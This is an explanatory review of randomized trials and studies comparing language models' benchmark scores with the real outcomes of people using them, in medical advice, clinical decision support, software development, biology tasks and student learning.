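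To see how information got lost, the researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message described only part of the problem. The user mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those 16, sometimes because the model asked, but never did in the other nine. Bean and colleagues describe one person with the gallstones scenario who did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

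Doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from only the referral letter and the patient's account matched their final diagnosis. An exam question already includes that account, so a high score doesn't show that a model can collect it.

Some users also asked questions that narrowed the conversation. Someone with a bleed around the brain who asks "Could this be related to stress?" may get an accurate answer about stress that doesn't help them.

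Small differences in wording could change the advice completely. Two people with the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but the extra detail was informative because sudden onset is a classic sign of this kind of bleed. Even without it, the advice to rest was dangerous, because the symptoms both users reported can also be signs of meningitis.

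The models made other mistakes that had little to do with missing information. In two conversations, a model gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In another, it focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the scenario. In one conversation, a model gave a user in Britain part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

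Even so, the models mentioned at least one relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Fewer than 34.5% of all answers were correct, so at most about half of those conversations can have ended in a correct answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions users put in their answers, 39% were right, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

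A user who listed every condition the model mentioned would have been correct about 69% of the time under the study's scoring. But about two in three of those conditions would have been wrong, and the user would still have needed medical knowledge to tell which ones to worry about.

Users made the choice in different ways. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately held back a symptom to check the model's suggestions. In a conversation about kidney stones, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, and the user steered it back to the right conclusion. Some people without medical training can handle a model's mistakes, but too few did in this trial.

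### How much of the gap a better benchmark could show

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the data from this trial to split the gap into parts. They treat a benchmark as a set of assumptions about how people will use the system, and write the gap as a sum:

performance in use − performance on the benchmark = sum of the effects of each assumption that fails

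To estimate the effects, they changed one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Relevant condition named | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets the doctors' full description | 95% | |
| The model gets a single message written by a user | 83% | −12 points |
| The model has a whole conversation with the user | 64% | −19 points |
| The user gives the final answer | 34% | −30 points |

The 31 points lost in the first two changes are visible in the conversations, so a benchmark could in principle include them by using messages from real users and letting the conversation continue. The remaining 30 points depend on what people do with the suggestions, which no record of the model's output can show. Raman and colleagues conclude that even a well-designed benchmark could close only about half the gap, and that closing the rest requires behavioural studies or trials.

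The even split is rough. Raman and colleagues found the last 30 points by subtraction, so that part also includes any other difference between a model's answer and a person's, such as the length of their lists. Bean and colleagues counted relevant suggestions in an average of about 69% of conversations, not 64%, which would make the split closer to 26 and 35 points. The sizes of the first two effects would also have been different if the researchers had introduced them in the opposite order. Raman and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration from one trial, but each part is large under either count.

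The conversations included a relevant condition 64% of the time, but users ended up with a correct answer only 34% of the time, about half as often. If every conversation had included a relevant condition and users had still kept about half of them, they would have scored about 50%, hardly better than the control group's 47%. If users had instead kept every relevant suggestion from the same conversations, they would have scored 64%. As with the fall-risk score, improving the accuracy of the suggestions has a limited effect while people act on only half of them.

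Raman and colleagues want each benchmark to come with a "BenchmarkCard" that lists such assumptions. The card would record who wrote the questions, whether they contain all the necessary information, and whether the test treats the system's output as the final decision. A hospital could then check which of these assumptions hold for its own patients. Nobody has yet tested whether the cards would lead to better decisions.

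### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether two tests that are easier to run would have predicted their results. In one, they gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. Their exam scores were higher than users' accuracy at naming conditions in all 30 pairings of model and scenario, and higher than users' accuracy at choosing a service in 26.

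The exam scores overestimated users' accuracy and were also poor predictors of which scenarios users would find hard, so correcting them is harder than subtracting a fixed amount. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer. This comparison was coarse, with as few as six exam questions for one condition (tinnitus), so it could have missed a moderate relationship between exam scores and user accuracy.

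In the other test, the language model GPT-4o replaced the participants. It played a patient with no medical knowledge, discussed the scenario with one of the three models in simple language, and answered the same two questions. These simulated patients did considerably better than real people, naming a relevant condition in 61% of cases and choosing the right service in 57%.

The simulated patients were also much more uniform than the real ones. In 26 of the 30 pairings, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right service or all chose a wrong one. In scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher at choosing a service, real patients tended to score only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, the two scores were unrelated. A developer who relied on the simulation would have been too optimistic and looked for problems in the wrong scenarios.

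### The same comparison with maths and physics questions

Medical advice could be an unusually hard case. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned more ordinary questions into conversations with a chatbot. They chose 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. In the main study, 650 people in the United States each answered three questions alone and then nine with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, earning ten cents for each correct answer.

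Half of the participants, chosen at random, tried each of the nine questions alone before they could use the chatbot, and the other half could use it immediately. Participants couldn't copy and paste the questions, because the researchers wanted to imitate a person who has a question in mind. Separately, they gave each model every question 50 times.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, using data from people who could go straight to the chatbot. The "alone" columns for people differ between the two models because each model had different participants.

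| Subject | People alone | With GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone | People alone | With Llama | Llama alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78 | 92 | 99 | 81 | 86 | 88 |
| High-school maths | 41 | 70 | 85 | 45 | 62 | 64 |
| College maths | 28 | 52 | 73 | 40 | 46 | 41 |
| Physics | 55 | 84 | 97 | 46 | 67 | 62 |
| Moral judgement | 73 | 79 | 72 | 79 | 72 | 49 |

In ChatBench, people with GPT-4o did worse on maths and physics than GPT-4o alone but far better than people alone, a clear benefit that the medical trial did not find. The type of question may partly explain the difference, but the comparison groups also differed. People working alone in ChatBench could not look anything up, whereas the control group in the medical trial could use the internet. The medical trial is therefore closer to usual practice, and the ChatBench gains might shrink if the people working alone could use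 a search engine.

The benchmark also exaggerated the difference between the models. GPT-4o alone was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama alone on average, but people with GPT-4o were only 9 points more accurate than people with Llama. Among those who had tried the question first, the difference was 5 points. These figures might well change someone's choice between an expensive model and a cheap one.

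The answer format also affected the model's score. Many leaderboards require a model to reply with a single letter. In that format, GPT-4o got 49% of the high-school maths questions right, compared with 85% when it could write out its reasoning. People using it got 70%. The single-letter score therefore underestimated what people would achieve with the model by 21 points, while the score from the more realistic format overestimated it by 15.

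Only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark, with the user restating the question almost exactly, getting an answer and submitting it. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the user answered wrongly although GPT-4o alone got the question right every time. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of these. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Often the user had asked a related but different question or left out a number that the problem needed. Most of the loss therefore happened before the user had a correct answer to accept or reject, whereas in the medical trial the stages before and after that point contributed about equally.

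Conversation also sometimes helped the model answer correctly. When a user with the model got a question right that the model alone almost always got wrong, the model had given the user the correct answer in nearly half the conversations.

Chang and colleagues also built a simulated user. They trained GPT-4o on the real conversations about 60% of the questions, then had it discuss the remaining questions with each model. Without this training, the simulated user made too few mistakes, and its results had a correlation of only about 0.4 with those of real users. Results from asking each model the questions directly had a higher correlation, at 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama. Training raised the simulated user's correlation to 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama, which beat direct questioning clearly for GPT-4o but only slightly for Llama. The simulated user had learned from conversations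 with the same two models, so it is unclear whether it could replace trials with real users for a new model.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People using an assistant can go wrong by accepting bad advice (over-reliance) or rejecting good advice (under-reliance), and reducing one often increases the other. Suppose an assistant is right on 90 of 100 questions, and its user, working alone, has a 60% chance of getting each one right. If the user always accepts the assistant's answer, they get 90 right. If they overrule it on 20 questions at random, they get 84 right on average, 72 by accepting and 12 by overruling. If they overrule it only on the ten questions it gets wrong, they average 96. General warnings to trust AI more, or to trust it less, can't achieve this because they don't help the user tell which answers are wrong.

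ChatBench provides an example of over-reliance. Among people who answered alone before using the chatbot, 10% of correct answers became wrong after they used it. Some of these people may simply have changed their minds. But 54% of wrong answers became correct, so the chatbot helped overall. Someone who started with 50 right out of 100 would lose 5, gain 27, and end up with 72.

One cause is under-reliance, where people reject correct predictions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which participants saw an AI system's prediction before deciding whether a hotel review was fake. The system alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the system 69%. Participants would have scored 73% by accepting every prediction, so they must have rejected more correct predictions than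 wrong ones.

The same researchers ran the experiment with pictures of birds, using the same interface and a system that was again right 73% of the time. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. This would explain the medical results quite well, since someone who can't recognise gallstones is unlikely to know which of a chatbot's suggestions to believe.

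Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The researchers put the results on a common scale, Hedges' g, which gives the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
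|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone did better than AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI alone did better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

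AI systems helped people on average. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Exceptions were most likely on tasks that people did better than the AI. Working together may also help when the task is to create something, perhaps because the person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the system, but there were too few such results to be sure.

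Telling people how confident the system was, or explaining its predictions, made no significant difference in this meta-analysis. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is because participants rarely found out whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. When Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data, explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse performance than that of the person or the system alone, whichever was better (−0.31). Explanations with feedback were associated with a possible gain (+0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48).

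The feedback explanation is plausible, because people have difficulty learning when to trust an adviser if they never see the correct answer. But none of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Feedback may also be hard to provide for medical advice. A patient who stays at home and recovers usually never learns what the illness was, and one who stays at home with a bleed around the brain may die before learning from the mistake.

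### Has the gap narrowed with newer models?

Bean and colleagues' medical trial tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and ChatBench tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b. All of these models date from 2024, and most of the systems in the meta-analysis are older. Current models are far more capable, but nobody seems to have repeated the medical trial with real users and the models of 2026, so it isn't known whether they would produce the same result.

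More recent studies test newer models, but without users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports a 2026 evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, the odds of a different recommendation were nearly 12 times as high when the description mentioned that family or friends were playing down the symptoms, and most of the changed recommendations were less urgent.

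Part of that failure rate may come from the format of the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes an experiment with five newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models chose the right level of urgency about 64% of the time when limited to fixed options, and about 70% when they could reply freely to messages written in the style of a patient. However, researchers wrote those messages, and nobody had to decide what to do with the replies.

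*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. The later GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

Better medical knowledge alone can't have closed much of the gap in naming conditions, because the 2024 models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full description. Newer models could help more by asking about missing symptoms and by giving one clear recommendation instead of a list. They may well do both better than GPT-4o did, but a test that gives the model all the facts at once would not show this. Users' own knowledge may matter as much as the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model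 chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without.

The gap between users and models could widen while people benefit more. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people using an AI system fell furthest behind it when it was better than they were alone, but it also improved their performance most in those cases (by 0.74 standard deviations). If a new model chose the right service 90% of the time instead of 56%, and its users did so 65% of the time instead of 43%, the gap would grow from 13 points to 25, but many more people would go to the right place.

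Whether that counts as a benefit depends on what people would do otherwise, which has also changed since 2024. Bean and colleagues note that AI summaries in search results were still in limited use when they ran their trial. A control group told to use their usual sources at home would now include many people who ask a chatbot, so a new trial would also need a comparison group that uses ordinary health websites.

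## Do assistants with high scores improve people's work?

Assistants with high scores often improve people's work, but the results depend greatly on what researchers measure and when. Studies of assistants built on high-scoring language models have found better clinical notes, more correct answers and better practice work, but less change in later outcomes, such as whether patients recover or what students can do by themselves. Most participants were doing their own jobs or schoolwork, or spent weeks on the task, unlike the members of the public who asked chatbots about imaginary symptoms.

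### Health workers' care plans in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless et al., 2026) tested an assistant at two private clinics in the city of Kano between January and May 2025. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, according to the World Bank. The 21 health workers each had a three-year diploma. People with this training are sometimes the only clinicians patients see in understaffed public clinics.

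A health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan with a diagnosis, tests, drugs and advice. The assistant commented on the plan, and the worker could then revise it. A physician at the clinic independently examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment, so the assistant never affected anyone's care. Within a day or so, the physician rated the worker's plans from before and after the feedback, without knowing which was which.

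In response to the feedback, the workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of plans, the diagnosis in 41% and the tests in 33%. People disagree about whether these changes were improvements.

| Judge | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The health workers | 642 | The feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic doctors who read the notes | 59 | Plans with an error fell from 63% to 48% |
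| On-site physicians, same patients | 59 | Plans with an error fell from 93% to 90% (not significant) |
| On-site physicians, all rated patients | 450 | Plans with an error fell from 64% to 63% (not significant) |
| Laboratory tests | 354 to 575 | Fewer negative malaria tests, more negative tests for two other conditions, no clear rise in cases found |

The on-site physicians did see a few small improvements. The share of plans that left out a necessary drug fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, and the share that left out necessary advice fell by 2.2 points, from 41%. However, tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. When asked whether the original or revised plan would do less harm, they rated the two as equal about half the time and otherwise preferred the revised plan only slightly more often. The share of plans with the worst expected harm fell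 by about one percentage point, a borderline result that would matter if it were real. Nearly two-thirds of the original plans contained an error, so there was plenty of room for larger improvements.

The academic doctors were much more impressed. Some of the difference may be chance, because the study had only 59 patients and the margins of error on the two groups' error counts overlap. But the academics also favoured the revised plan by 25 percentage points when they compared it directly with the original, and the on-site physicians did not. Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the assistant recommended more treatment. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, while the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work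 for them.

The 59 patients were also an unusual group, chosen because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. If some of the original plans got harsh ratings by chance, the revised plans should have looked better by comparison even if the feedback did nothing. The physicians still saw no clear improvement.

Laboratory tests provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not a clinician had ordered them. After the feedback, workers ordered malaria tests for 50% of patients instead of 54%, without missing noticeably more cases, which is a modest gain. For anaemia, the picture was worse. Per 1,000 patients, the feedback led to about 54 more tests and found about two more cases, a number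 that could easily be zero, while about 98 people with anaemia still went untested. (The physicians missed about as many, so their judgement was no gold standard either.)

The assistant made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought the two plans closer. Members of the public had much the same difficulty with a chatbot's suggestions in the trial of medical advice. Missing information was also part of the problem, since the assistant's feedback improved a little when the researchers gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded.

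### From better notes to healthier patients in Kenya

The Nigerian study could not show whether patients got better. Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, come closer to showing this. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal, so clinicians don't have to remember to consult it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes the first study, which covered 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to Muriuki's *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (2025). These are substantial reductions in a busy clinic. But reviewers judged the errors from patient records, and Abaluck and colleagues point out that records omit whatever the clinician failed to notice or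 write down. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes might make the same care look better.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial at the same network that measured patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, mid-level clinicians who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without a version of AI Consult that used GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

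Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the difference because the two groups of clinicians were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 329 of the patients in the analysis and those without it saw 24. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it is not clear evidence of a benefit because the confidence interval includes 1.

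The result is also not good evidence that the tool has no effect. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, at most 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. That is small in absolute terms mainly because so few patients had a treatment failure. In relative terms, the interval includes a reduction of almost half in the odds of failure.

The trial was unlikely to detect a realistic effect. If half of the 20 failures per 1,000 patients result from treatment errors, and the tool prevents 13% of those errors, as in the first study, it would prevent 1.3 failures per 1,000 patients. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so even a good tool can prevent few failures. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still, and the researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in them.

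Judging by the visit notes, care clearly improved. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis as appropriate when the clinician had the tool (odds ratio 1.74), and the same was true of the treatment plan (1.71). NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre whose staff worked on the trial, announced the result under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), but also reported in its summary that short-term outcomes did not change significantly. The evidence for better decisions is weaker outside the notes. The researchers found no clear difference in antibiotic use for fever, malaria prescriptions, or treatment for high blood pressure, although some of the groups they compared were small.

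The tool may also have saved money. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient, and running the model cost about 4 cents. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and the 4 cents doesn't include building or maintaining the tool. Still, a clinic could reasonably adopt a safe tool that pays for itself, even without proof that the tool prevents illness.

In Kenya, the tool's advice was mostly good, but clinicians often didn't follow it fully. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert and rated its advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%, and the panel thought their response was justified in just 28%. More patients in Nairobi might have benefited if clinicians had acted on the advice, whereas in Kano, Nigeria, better advice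 would have helped. Penda's clinics also have regular audits and feedback, so the same tool could help more in clinics with lower standards.

### Developers who felt faster

Software is one of the fields where AI systems score highest, and most early trials of coding assistants were favourable. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) cites two experiments in which developers finished set tasks 56% and 21% faster with AI. Field studies in companies and on public projects found that output rose by 14% to 51%. But the set tasks were often small and self-contained, such as writing a very basic web server, and the field studies counted things like lines of code, which can increase without anyone getting more done.

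Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, designed a trial to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, which took about two hours on average. The researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI on a task only after it was listed, so nobody could redefine a task to suit the tool. The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When they could use AI, they mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant.

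Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

The result applies to a narrow group. These developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. An assistant has less to offer someone who already knows the code well. METR (2025) wrote, in a post about how it communicates its research, that it considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

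### The 2026 follow-up

The slowdown finding is out of date because both the tools and the developers' experience with them have changed. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can work through a task with little supervision. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
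|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Those who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a speed-up, but both are also consistent with no effect. METR thinks AI probably did make these developers faster. It thinks the true effect is likely larger than the table suggests, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

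Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI cuts the time needed by 5% on 80 of them and by 60% on the other 20, for an average saving of 16%. If the developer keeps those 20 tasks out of the experiment, the researchers will find a saving of only 5%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it can only balance the tasks that people submit.

METR had also cut the pay for the experiment from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR calls its data only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

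Surveys avoid the problem of unwilling participants, but they rely on the self-assessment that failed in the first trial. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast at the same tasks. Their median answers about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times as much, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes some low-priority tasks so quick that people start doing them. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though it matters little to the project.

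METR suspects that even the value figures are too high. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group, though they may do different work or have overcorrected. The researchers also examined seven people who gave at least two estimates of tenfold gains or more. They could see public work from only two of these people, and were confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey may also have attracted enthusiasts.

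Together, these studies make it likely that experienced developers saved time by using AI by early 2026, but how much is unclear. A threefold speedup is well outside the intervals from the second experiment. However, that experiment missed the people and tasks with the most to gain, and newer models came out before the survey.

### Novices in a laboratory and at a computer

Two research teams in biology provide an unusually direct contrast because they tested similar models on similar people but measured different things. Both wanted to know the models' uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Governments and AI companies care about uplift in biology because the same skills can serve medicine or do harm. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026, a researcher's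 reflections on the first study), but nobody knew whether a beginner could use the model's ability to get practical results.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both groups worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

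Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). One more or one fewer success in either group would have changed the comparison, so these results show little except that the work was very hard for beginners. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

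Other measures were more favourable. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. On the task with the biggest difference, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, and those with models typically succeeded several days sooner. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the planned comparison, but the data as a whole best support a modest benefit.

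*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks done on a computer. Researchers from the data company Scale AI, the research group SecureBio and several universities gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of difficult biology questions and coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, answered about 17% correctly, a little more than three times the roughly 5% for those with only the internet. The paper describes the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

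The novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets, and beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. On the virology questions, novices with models scored 28%, experts 22% and novices without models 5%. The experts also had no models, and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. In the one set where models made no clear difference, everyone had received the key scientific paper, so there was less for a model to add. An accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models also make that result harder to interpret.

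As in the trials of medical advice and exam questions, the models often scored higher alone than people did with their help. On one set of questions, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices who used models scored 25%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, on which people with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. However, some participants had found questions from that test online, which might have helped them.

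The contrast between the two studies is probably real, since a threefold increase lies outside the laboratory trial's interval. A plausible explanation is that a model can answer questions almost by itself, whereas laboratory work also takes manual skill, practice and the ability to see what has gone wrong. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also didn't know enough to spot a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. On the one task with enough successes to check, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful.

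The computer study is still useful because some real work consists of finding and interpreting information. However, its outcome was a benchmark score. It shows that people using the models gain much of the models' ability to answer such questions, but it doesn't show what those people could then do in a laboratory.

### Students with the assistant and after it

For a programmer, the outcome is the finished software, and it hardly matters who wrote each line. A student's answers to practice problems are useful only if the student learns from producing them. The same assistant can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on when its effect is measured.

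*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. The students practised maths in sessions that covered about 15% of the year's curriculum. One group had only their textbook. A second could also use GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, a version of the same model that gave hints without revealing the answer. All the students then took an exam without AI.

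| Compared with students who had only the textbook | Practice, with the assistant | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

The figures come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* confirms that the GPT Tutor group did no better on the exam than the textbook group. If students with the textbook had averaged 50 marks on both the practice problems and the exam, students with GPT Base would have averaged 74 on the practice problems and about 42 on the exam. A school's decision to buy or ban the chatbot would therefore have depended on which of the two results it looked at.

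The likely reason is that students let GPT Base solve the problems for them. The researchers call the chatbot a "crutch", and Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of Bastani's business school, reports that the group did not learn the underlying concepts well enough. The GPT Tutor result supports this explanation, since withholding the answers largely removed the harm. Practice scores were also a poor surrogate (a quick measure used in place of the outcome people care about), because the students with GPT Tutor more than doubled theirs but learned no more than the students with a textbook.

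The students who lost their chatbot for the exam did worse than students who had never had one, so they had missed some of the learning that the others gained. For some skills, such as long division for accountants, it may still be unfair to test students without a tool they will have for the rest of their lives. But Bastani has also argued that people need basic skills to use AI tools well, which fits the evidence from Nigeria and from the biology laboratory.

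AI can improve learning when teachers decide how students use it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes a trial in science and engineering courses between early 2025 and mid-2026. It included 50 classes from newly randomised courses and 17 more from courses that stayed in the trial for another term. The researchers randomised whole courses so that every student in a class had the same access. Instructors chose their measures of learning before they knew whether their course would use AI, so they could not pick whichever measure turned out well. The result is consistent with the difference between GPT Base and GPT Tutor, but AI improved learning in this trial, while the hints in Turkey only prevented harm.

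Agweyu and colleagues worry that clinicians who rely on automated reasoning could lose some of their own skill. Their trial couldn't detect this because it lasted only about three months and never took the tool away. This loss may not matter to a clinic whose tool is always available, but a clinician who has stopped practising a diagnosis will be worse off when the network fails or the tool is wrong.

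### Who gained, and who could tell

The gains were largest where the assistant's output was nearly the finished product, as with a fuller clinical note, an answer to a biology question or a solved practice problem. They were smaller or uncertain where the result also depended on how a patient's body responded, how well an untrained person did the lab work or what a student remembered. This pattern isn't a general rule about AI. Some of the later outcomes were also rare or hard to measure, and the trials in Kenya and in the biology laboratory could have missed worthwhile benefits.

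Experience didn't consistently predict who would gain. Becker and colleagues cite several studies in which less experienced workers benefited most. The novices at a computer and the experienced developers who slowed down fit that pattern, but the health workers in Kano do not. They made many errors and had a lot to gain, but they could not tell good recommendations from bad ones. Inexperienced people may gain most when they can use an answer as it stands, and less when they have to judge or adapt it first.

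People's own impressions were a poor guide to the size of the benefit, and sometimes to its direction.

| People with the assistant | What they believed | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers in Nigeria | It helped them provide better care in 95% of visits | On-site physicians found errors in about 1 percentage point fewer plans |
| Developers in early 2025 | Tasks took 20% less time | Tasks took 19% more time |
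| Novices in the laboratory | Less help by week 8 than they had thought in week 2 | No clear gain in completion, probably a modest gain in progress |
| Novices at a computer | Completely sure of some answers | About 45% of those answers were right |

The health workers reported an error in only 0.5% of visits, but in a final survey more than half of them agreed that the assistant had made errors. Having to write an explanation for each report may have put them off. A company that collected only the ratings from each visit would have concluded that its product almost never made errors.

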